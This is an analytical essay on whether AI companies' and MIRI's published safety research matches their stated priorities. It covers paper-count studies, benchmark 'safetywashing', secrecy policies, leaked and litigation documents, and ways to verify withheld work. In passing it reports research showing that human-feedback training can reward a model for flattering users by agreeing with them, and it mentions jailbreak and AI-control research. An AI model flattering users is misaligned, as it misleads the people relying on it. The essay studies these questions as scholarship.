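*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

The researchers first searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" or "GPT". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected papers and posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, though not from Meta's. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. They kept roughly half of these, selecting those that used at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust". A language model then screened the selected papers and excluded about two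 thirds.

A language model also assigned each surviving paper to one of eight topics based on its title and abstract. Strauss and colleagues call this model o3-mini in their text but GPT-4o-mini in their chart notes, so anyone reproducing the sorting would have to guess which one they used. They split credit for joint papers by authorship, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This is a fair way to divide credit between institutions, but it doesn't measure effort, because a paper by fifty people at one company still counts as one.

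After this adjustment, about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with one in eight at the universities. Strauss and colleagues showed the split by topic in bar charts, without percentages. The companies published most on testing and evaluation, followed by alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Privacy and security, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and ethics and bias were in the middle. The companies published least on risks from deployed products, on policy, and on the safety of AI agents.

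The finding that attracted most attention was that few papers studied systems people already use. Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for eight subjects: medicine, finance, misinformation, accuracy, commercial uses, copyright, disclosure, and behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them.

Those are percentages of all generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety, so they do not show that 96% of companies' safety research ignores deployed products. The researchers also report what proportion of the papers on each subject counted as safety research. From those proportions, one can estimate that roughly 110 of the 690 or so safety papers from companies and universities combined, about a sixth, touched on one of the eight subjects.

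The keywords are also a fairly crude filter. Those for behavioural problems included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so a study of lonely people who become attached to a chatbot might contain none of them. Papers can also be missing for other reasons. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their dataset seemed to lack OpenAI's best-known paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, although the dataset included an earlier version without its citation count.

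Even so, it seems very unlikely that a search with better keywords would find many more papers. The companies had about six papers on behavioural problems after the adjustment for authorship, and no company or university paper dealt with addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with unlikely but catastrophic events. The second explanation makes it harder to use the study to test whether companies' research matches their stated priorities. A company that says its greatest fear is losing control of a very capable model should publish mostly on alignment and testing, as these companies do. Strauss and colleagues' view that those are the wrong priorities is reasonable, but a company can follow the wrong priorities faithfully, so the gaps don't necessarily mean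 that the companies are insincere.

Persuasion and misinformation are different because the companies themselves list them among the serious risks. The critics can therefore point to a gap between what companies say and what they publish without supplying priorities of their own. But the critics also have a position to defend, since they work for the AI Disclosures Project and conclude that companies should disclose more data. Their counts are fairly easy to check, but their account of the causes calls for more caution.

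### The 2024 mapping and a rough successor

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had made a smaller count the year before. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or its first author worked for the company, and if it could help developers avoid large-scale accidents or misuse. Of the 80 papers they found, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness to unusual inputs and 9 about safety evaluations.

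Some areas had almost no papers. One paper covered "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it. None covered the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or "control", which means limiting the damage a model could do if it were working against its developer.

The first version of the study found only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded another 19, nearly a quarter of the corrected total. Delaney and colleagues apologised, explained the error and kept the old version available, as researchers should. But IAPS's web page for the study still gave the old figure after the correction. Since a simple count of three companies' papers can be this far off, small differences between organisations in such counts are weak evidence.

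Delaney and colleagues knew that companies keep some research to themselves, so they also asked what each company stood to gain from each kind of work, considering its reputation, its regulatory obligations and the usefulness of its products. Learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would pursue it even if it cared nothing for safety. They predicted that model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance by mathematical proof) would stay neglected unless somebody else paid for them. They aimed to help funders avoid duplicating the companies' work, and they deliberately left the companies' professed values out of the analysis because they thought it unclear how a concern about catastrophe would translate into a choice of research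 topics. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about using their numbers to judge sincerity.

Strauss and colleagues reused part of this dataset and thought their own results broadly confirmed it. Lennart Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* is a rougher count that goes up to 2025. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was mostly a product of 2023.

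A commenter then pointed out that Finke's program had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. The commenter listed more than a dozen posts that appeared only there. Finke agreed and said that a second version would have to include them. The decline might therefore be real, or Anthropic might have started putting its safety posts on the alignment blog instead.

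Another commenter raised a problem that including more blogs would not fix. None of these companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, which makes safety's share of their research look larger than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which makes safety's share look smaller. The share of public output devoted to safety therefore depends heavily on what else a company is willing to publish. Finke had said from the start that the analysis accurately measured something that might have little to do with the question.

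### Safetywashing

All these counts include work labelled "safety" with little or no checking of whether the label is accurate. Critics of "safetywashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, argue that some of this work doesn't deserve the label because it makes models more capable without making them any safer than ordinary progress would.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Many of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They reasoned that if the most capable models always score highest on a "safety" benchmark, a company can improve its safety score just by building a bigger model.

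They first took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and so on, and put them all on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j \, b_{ij}$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight that the method gives to that benchmark. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models.

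For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hardly distinct from a capability test. In the selected results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

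| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Withstanding attempts to get round a model's refusals | −28% to −43% |
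| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The weapons benchmark correlated with it as strongly as ETHICS did, but negatively, so nobody could use it to present a bigger model as a safer one.

The clearest example of this is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. A company using this score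 could therefore announce that its new model was much better calibrated when it was only more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues suggested three ways in which capability work comes to be called safety work. People assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be about safety; companies want to look responsible; and researchers describe their projects in whatever terms will please a grantmaker. None of these requires anyone to lie. The correlations they reported can show that capability work could be presented as safety work, but not how often this happens. They gave one example, in which Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators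 had included that part only for comparison.

Two members of the team had led work on benchmarks that came out well in the study, including the one behind the jailbreak tests, so readers might wonder whether the team was promoting its own work. But the criticism is more credible because Dan Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the study, had also led the creation of ETHICS, which did badly.

### Objections and later findings

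Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post introducing the study, raised the main statistical objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training. A benchmark might therefore measure safety well and still correlate with capability, because companies improved both at once. If companies started removing dangerous biological knowledge from their best models, the weapons benchmark would begin to correlate positively with capability even if its questions stayed the same. Someone could also deliberately get a low correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

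One of the researchers largely conceded this, saying that the correlations depend on the models and ability tests chosen and do not reveal an intrinsic connection. The researcher described them as a practical starting point for guessing which safety problems will remain as models improve. This claim is more modest than what some readers took from the paper, but it is still useful to funders, who would rather not pay for something that will happen anyway.

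Another reader asked about the size of the change. If every model scores between 70 and 71 on a benchmark, the scores might correlate very strongly with capability, but no company will advertise an improvement of half a point. The researcher agreed that the variation between models matters too and that the paper could have explained this better.

The correlations also come from comparing different models. A team that applies a new technique to one model and measures the change on TruthfulQA has held the model fixed, so its result may be good safety research. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but they argue that such norms are weak and that researchers drop them once a benchmark becomes popular.

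Later work supports the general warning but casts doubt on the simple sorting of benchmarks into good and bad. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour when they act as agents, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality as judged by users, so a safety benchmark can do more than reward bigger models. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, though, because random scores would also correlate weakly with quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared benchmarks that had passed the test of Ren and colleagues and found that many of them hardly correlated with each other. The exceptions were the three jailbreak tests, which correlated strongly.

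The choice of models matters even more than the forum readers had feared. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One measure from the R-Judge benchmark is the proportion of harmless behaviour that a model correctly recognises as harmless. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. R-Judge's main score also had a problem, because a program that called everything unsafe would have scored 0.69, more than five of the 21 models with usable results.

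*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models scored on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were meant to measure some aspect of safety. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, the bias benchmark that Google DeepMind had used, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. When companies release a model, this score is often the only bias result they report.

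This problem also affects portfolio comparisons. A language model that sorts papers by title and abstract will file a paper using BBQ under "bias", and the evaluator will credit the company with work on bias. The count may be accurate even if readers learn little from the research about whether the company's models are biased.

### What a mismatch can mean

If a careful comparison shows that an organisation publishes very little on the danger it talks about most, its leaders may not believe what they say. They may also be keeping the work secret, finding it hard to turn into papers, or leaving it to others.

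Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for a gap between stated priorities and published work in some fields than in others. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on defending a model against attacks could teach attackers how to get round the defence, whereas papers on interpretability do little harm. In an example with invented numbers, an insincere company leaves a gap 80% of the time in either field. A sincere company leaves one 50% of the time in defence research, where it has good reasons for silence, but only 15% of the time in interpretability. A donor who starts at even odds would then put the chance of insincerity at about 62% after finding a gap in defence research, and 84% after finding one in interpretability.

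Published work also overrepresents topics that are easy to publish. Researchers can study interpretability without the largest models, and the results suit academic papers, so one would expect many papers on it whatever an organisation's priorities were. A team that spends two years securing a company's servers might have nothing to submit to a conference.

Division of labour is a good reason for a company not to publish on a topic when others can do the research. A company could reasonably leave much research on bias to universities, which already do a lot of it. The reason is weak for research on deployed products, because the companies have the records of how people use them and outside researchers mostly don't, so hardly anybody else can do that research. Strauss and colleagues point out that such records might also expose a company to lawsuits. A gap in research on deployed products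 is therefore better evidence that the company's researchers lack the freedom to publish than that its leaders are insincere about the risk of catastrophe.

A close match between a company's stated priorities and its publications doesn't by itself show that the company is sincere. A company that cared only about profit would still have published many papers on human feedback, because the technique improves its product. Papers that such a company would have had no reason to write are much better evidence. For example, Anthropic's researchers helped to show that training on human feedback can reward a model for agreeing with people instead of being right. Publishing a flaw in the method that made chatbots popular suggests that the company is somewhat sincere and that its researchers have some freedom.

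Organisations could remove much of the guesswork by stating each year how many researchers and how much computing power they assign to each topic. Unlike the research itself, these figures would be of very little use to attackers.

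## Published reports and internal agendas

Without such figures, outsiders have to infer an organisation's internal agenda from what it releases. Its published and internal work can differ for three main reasons. Researchers may still be checking results or writing them up. The organisation may be keeping results secret because they could help someone do harm. Or a manager may have suppressed them because they were unwelcome.

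These cases look the same on any given day because there is no paper in any of them, but over a few years they should leave different evidence.

The contents of a late paper often show how long it was delayed. A paper that comes out in 2026 and tests only models from 2024 probably waited a long time for publication. Favourable and unfavourable findings should be delayed about equally often.

If an organisation withholds research for safety reasons, the gaps in its published work should be mainly in dangerous subjects. An organisation with a real safety policy can announce it in advance, and will withhold flattering and embarrassing results alike if they would help an attacker. The policy should also have disadvantages for the organisation, such as the loss of donors or recruits who wanted to see the work.

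Suppressing unfavourable results skews a company's published record. Suppose a company compares its model with its rivals' in 40 safety tests and wins 20. If half the results are missing because they are late or dangerous to publish, the company will still have won about half of the tests it did publish. If managers instead release all 20 wins and only five of the losses, it will appear to have won 80% of the tests. Outsiders who run similar tests and find a 50% win rate then have good reason to be suspicious, even if they never see a suppressed paper. They should first check that the tests are similar, because a company may do better on its own tests by having trained for them.

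The researchers may instead have found nothing worth publishing. An organisation in this position will be tempted to describe its silence as caution, and donors can't easily tell whether this is true. MIRI's secret research is a useful case because MIRI explained its reasons for secrecy at the start and later reported how the work had turned out.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would not publish most of its results. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all its findings.

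The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a programme it had started in 2017. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a method of making many small adjustments that each reduce the system's errors. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand and steer from the beginning. Its researchers were building software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares said little else about the programme, and said MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon.

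He gave five reasons for the policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
- Its half-finished thoughts would be of little use to others, much as Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks were less useful than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.
- Researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to write up their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
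- Insights about safety might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
- Even if such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to settle it before telling the world than before telling a colleague.

Commentators who describe MIRI's policy of withholding research simply as a precaution against dangerous knowledge leave out much of MIRI's case for it. MIRI also says that it is in a hurry, that its notes would confuse people and that writing papers is a distraction, and any research group could say the same.

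Soares explained the danger with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on an answer. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it couldn't speed up anyone's AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that spreading them might do harm if they were like probability theory. He thought it could take years to find out which they were.

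He also argued that machine learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's existing theories. Both claims can be true, since an idea can be useless today and dangerous in ten years. But together they make it hard to think of evidence against the policy that an outsider could observe. If nobody used MIRI's published results, that would fit the claim that the work was at an early stage, and if somebody did, that would fit the claim that it was dangerous.

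His evidence that secrecy helped people think came from the researchers, including himself. MIRI had held retreats where everyone understood that nothing they said would be repeated outside, and participants reported that their brainstorming went further. People are not very good judges of their own brainstorming, and a conversation without critics may well feel more productive than it is.

Soares said openly that he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less outside feedback, do less to help other people's research along, and have the expense and awkwardness of keeping secrets. It would also find it harder to raise money, because prospective donors would struggle to know whether its work was worth supporting. MIRI would try to offset the recruiting problem, and Soares was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he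 thought MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full.

This candour is modest evidence of sincerity. An organisation using secrecy to hide idleness would not want to remind donors that they could no longer check on its work, though most would have noticed anyway. Soares also explained that MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier partly because it had needed the money more. By 2018 it had a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. A nonprofit that relies on donations from thousands of strangers would find it hard to stop showing them its work.

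### How a sympathetic donor responded

One donor, who wrote a long comparison of AI safety charities every December, had to decide almost immediately how to respond to the policy. The donor had been a summer fellow at the Singularity Institute, had friends at MIRI and had given it money for many years. For each comparison, the donor read what each organisation had produced that year and weighed it against the budget. For 2018, MIRI had made very little available to read apart from some forum posts, and it planned to spend around $4.8 million the next year.

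The donor didn't want to push researchers into revealing something dangerous to get a grant, and thought that if the world needed secret research, MIRI was about as suitable as anyone to do it. But a group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything, because it enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Giving money to anyone who claimed to have important secrets would attract charlatans. The donor recalled that MIRI had withheld something for similar reasons in 2010 and, as far as the donor knew, had never released it, though perhaps everyone had forgotten about it.

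In the end the donor gave MIRI nothing that year, citing mainly the lack of disclosure but also MIRI's large budget and reserves. Soares had predicted roughly this reaction, and here it came from someone who started out on MIRI's side. The donor had no evidence about the research and decided that a good reputation was not enough to go on, so this doesn't show that the research was bad.

### What became of the secret research

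MIRI's review of its work in 2018 shows how secrecy interfered with the good habit of publicly predicting research progress and later scoring the predictions. A year earlier, Scott Garrabrant, who led its Agent Foundations research, had publicly predicted modest progress in two areas and slightly less in three others. When he scored the published work, it matched his prediction in two areas and fell short in three.

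MIRI warned readers not to treat these scores as a measure of its overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. The shortfall could therefore mean the researchers had discovered less than he hoped, or had published less of what they discovered. MIRI then stopped making such predictions, saying it couldn't tell in advance what it would disclose. That is a fair reason, but the decision ended one of the few exercises in the field that let outsiders compare an organisation's expectations with its results.

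MIRI's reports on its internal research were positive at first. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and MIRI described its progress that year as steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. At the end of 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. Some staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the work and others had moved on to different experiments.

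Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The cause matters to donors because poor execution would count against MIRI's competence and the difficulty of the subject mostly would not. Outsiders couldn't find out which it was, because MIRI reported the failure but not what it had tried. In those two years its annual spending rose from just over $3.75 million to just over $7.4 million, although some of the increase paid for moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

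MIRI's announcement that its secret research had failed counts in favour of its sincerity. Nobody outside could have exposed the failure, and an organisation that wanted to keep raising money for secret work could have kept quiet about it for years. The announcement also makes the earlier secrecy look less like a cover for idleness, although it doesn't show that the research was ever dangerous to publish.

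Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's move to secrecy was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It generated less data than one might have hoped. The research failed, but a single case can't separate the effect of secrecy from the difficulty of replacing gradient descent. MIRI had predicted that secrecy would deprive it of feedback, but most ambitious research fails, including published research.

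The 2020 update also shows why judging an organisation by counting its papers can mislead. MIRI said that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research overall. The results it highlighted that year were two theoretical frameworks, one for describing agents and another for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all of one's hypotheses. An evaluator who sorted MIRI's publications by topic would have found mathematicians developing theories of agency and missed the software project that had been MIRI's largest focus for several years.

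In 2023 MIRI changed course again and put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anybody would solve the technical problem in time, and had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they expected. They now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. This work is much easier for outsiders to follow, because a campaign has to reach people to succeed.

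Questions about the earlier period continued. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the last several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested, MIRI could at least report the hours spent on them, what kind of project they were, whether they were ongoing and what had resulted.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was giving his own opinion, replied that MIRI didn't publish full lists of this kind because it wanted the freedom to try many odd things without justifying each one, not because it wanted secrecy. He said it looked for donors who were content with that. He called the big research push absolutely the right bet but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but by MIRI's own account it began in 2017 and was largely over by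 December 2020. He also thought MIRI's private estimates of whether a project would succeed had been quite accurate.

That last claim would be good evidence of competence if anyone could check it. A record like Garrabrant's public forecasts would have let people do so. Sabien's reply also weakens the safety explanation. If danger isn't the reason for the missing figures, a donor should treat their absence as they would at any other charity.

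### Working on a secret project

Secrecy can also affect the judgement of the people who work under it. One former participant agreed at 23 to work on a non-public project at MIRI, and later called this really risky for one's own judgement. A person who can't discuss the work with friends or outside experts has only colleagues to tell them when it has stopped making sense, and those colleagues can't discuss it with outsiders either. The former participant still thought such risks were sometimes sensible, and said that MIRI knew about this one and made some effort to reduce it.

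Colleagues may not be much help if they can't discuss their work with each other either. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a forum post by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes an instruction not to ask other researchers what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Researchers were supposed to go to an executive instead, who could put them in touch with people doing similar work. One of MIRI's leaders replied that many of the post's claims were rooted in truth but oddly distorted.

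Another reader pointed out that rules like this are normal for people who work on classified government projects. But governments usually let outsiders with a security clearance, such as a committee of legislators, inspect those projects. A small nonprofit would have to arrange its own outside inspection.

### Publication controls at companies

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold research, since competitors can use what they publish. This makes a decision not to publish harder to interpret, because a company can cite safety when its real reason is commercial, and sometimes both reasons apply.

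OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told the publication Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side and that there was room for research with no obvious product use. He thought it would probably be harder to stay insulated now.

In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had spoken to seven current and former research scientists. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth releasing. One employee said the company had stopped research that showed its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than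 rivals.

The embargo delays publication, which outsiders could confirm by comparing the dates on papers with the dates of the experiments. Blocking a paper because it made Gemini look unsafe would be suppression. But the same employee said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might have looked like a hostile act, even though the paper would have made Google look better by comparison. If both accounts are right, the managers were trying to avoid trouble in general as well as bad news about their own product, and the published record would be less contentious than the full findings but not necessarily more favourable to Google.

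Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses, and said it regularly published them after giving the affected firms time to respond. The accusation about Gemini rests on an anonymous source and readers can't inspect the paper, so it is a reason to check for a lopsided record but doesn't prove that one exists.

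In December 2025 Wired reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research. Four people told the magazine that the company had become more reluctant to release work on how AI might harm jobs and preferred to publish favourable findings. At least two members of the economics team had left, one of them after telling colleagues that the team was drifting from research into advocacy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman said OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and broadened its economic research.

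Safety is a very weak excuse for withholding this research, because an estimate of how many clerks will lose their jobs would not help anyone build a weapon. If the sources are right, the likely explanations are commercial or political, which makes the case more worrying than a missing paper on how to attack a model. It is also easier to check than most, because economists outside OpenAI can study wages and employment without its permission. If they keep finding losses in occupations where OpenAI's papers report only gains, that would suggest the company is publishing selectively.

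### What internal documents can add

Reading both an organisation's public statements and its private ones is the surest way to compare them. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did this for the oil company ExxonMobil in a 2017 paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications*. The company had said that critics were picking out a few embarrassing documents, and had challenged people to read the full set.

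Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents written between 1977 and 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 publications without peer review and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times in the style of opinion pieces. They recorded each document's position on whether climate change was real and caused by people, whether it was serious and whether it was solvable. They allowed for doubts that were reasonable given the science at the time.

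Among the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did so, while 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had contributed to climate science and misled the public about it.

The company's researchers had been honest in their scientific papers, which were consistent with its internal research. Anyone who only counted the papers would have thought well of the company. The problem was what it told people who would never read a journal. An evaluator of an AI company should therefore compare its papers with its advertisements and with what its lobbyists tell legislators, which doesn't require leaked documents.

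ExxonMobil objected that activists had helped pay for the study, which received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. It hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of analysis, who criticised the sampling and coding and considered the results unreliable. In 2020 one of its vice-presidents added in the same journal that Exxon and Mobil had been separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal documents came mostly from Exxon, so the study partly compared one company's private views with another's advertising.

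This was the best objection, because a company can't contradict itself through advertisements it didn't place. Supran and Oreskes responded by analysing a larger set of advertorials and treating the companies separately. They found that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. The same problem could easily arise with AI companies, several of which have merged, split or changed their legal form. An evaluator has to check that the private and public statements come from the same organisation and from about the same time.

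The internal documents were also not a random sample. Journalists had found many of them, and nobody outside the company knows how many others exist. This matters less than it might, because the main contrast Supran and Oreskes found also holds between the peer-reviewed papers and the advertisements, both of which were public all along.

### The exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI

The closest equivalents to such documents in AI are the years of emails and private notes that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its original purpose.

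When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. A few weeks later its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He considered sharing everything the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied that he agreed.

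OpenAI released this exchange to show that Musk had known about the plan. It also shows that OpenAI's founders privately expected openness to be temporary when the public had little reason to think so. Sutskever's reason was at least partly safety, because he worried about unscrupulous people with a great deal of computing power. The reference to recruitment is harder to excuse, because the recruits were presumably among those who believed the launch announcement.

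Other exhibits concern OpenAI's legal form. In late 2017 its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in private notes that he didn't want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been a lie if they turned it into a for-profit company a few months later. Musk's lawyers presented such passages as evidence of a plan to deceive him. OpenAI said the lawyers had quoted the passages out of context, and that Musk himself had favoured a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it.

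A diary is good evidence of what a person thought on a certain date, but weaker evidence of what they decided, because people use diaries to try out ideas that they later reject. Someone who writes that a statement would be a lie may be about to make it or may be persuading himself not to. Brockman helped to run OpenAI, but his diary is a record of his own thoughts, not of the organisation's position.

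The larger difficulty is that each side's lawyers choose which documents to use. Suppose a company has 100,000 emails and memos, and a lawyer needs 20 damaging ones. If perhaps one document in 1,000 looks bad at a sincere company and one in 100 at an insincere one (these numbers are also invented), the lawyer has 100 to choose from in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The lawyer can find 20 either way, so the jury can't use that number to judge whether the company is sincere. The jury can judge only from the contents, when a document is of a kind that a sincere company would almost never produce.

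Selected documents can't show how common a view was inside a company, or whether someone answered it in an unrecorded meeting. Supran and Oreskes could calculate the share of ExxonMobil's internal documents that acknowledged climate change because they had coded every one they could get, but nobody can calculate such a percentage from trial exhibits. The exhibits are most useful for establishing when things happened. Sutskever's email, for example, shows that OpenAI's founders were discussing a retreat from openness within weeks of publicly committing to it.

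### Partial remedies

Few organisations will wait for a lawsuit to release their files, and most have some research that they should keep private. They can still let outsiders check part of that research.

The simplest way to assess secret research is confidential review, in which someone trustworthy reads the work and tells others whether it is good. The donor who stopped giving to MIRI suggested that large donors could do this and then vouch for the work to smaller ones. MIRI had already done something similar in 2016, when it presented an unpublished result to two of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. The method depends entirely on the reviewer. A funder who has already paid for the research has some incentive to judge it favourably, and a company can choose a reviewer who is unlikely to raise objections. It would help if the organisation agreed beforehand to let the reviewer publish a short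 verdict, favourable or not, without asking permission.

A sealed record lets an organisation prove later what it knew or predicted at an earlier date. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. The organisation takes its document $m$, adds a long random number $r$ and publishes only

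$$h = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that $r$ and $m$ are joined together. Years later it releases $r$ and $m$, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is the same. The random number prevents people from guessing a short document, such as "we expect to fail", and testing the guess.

Garrabrant could have used this method for the forecasts that MIRI stopped publishing, sealing his predictions about the secret research in 2018 and opening them in 2020, after MIRI had given up on it. Readers would have learned whether MIRI's leaders had expected the failure, and Sabien would have had a record to cite when he called MIRI's estimates accurate.

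An organisation can misuse sealed records to look prescient. For example, it can seal all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions and later open only the correct one. To rule this out, an organisation should number its sealed documents and promise to open every one by a fixed date, perhaps with a trusted outsider checking any that are still too dangerous to release. Even then, a seal proves only that a document existed on a certain day, not that the research in it is good.

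An organisation can also publish its rules for withholding information. Conjecture, a London start-up, released its internal policy on "infohazards", by which it meant information that could speed up the arrival of very capable AI. It said that some of its staff were certain to work on projects involving such information, because safety research can turn up ways to make AI more powerful. It also invited criticism of the policy. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object when the organisation breaks them, but it doesn't show how much the organisation is holding back.

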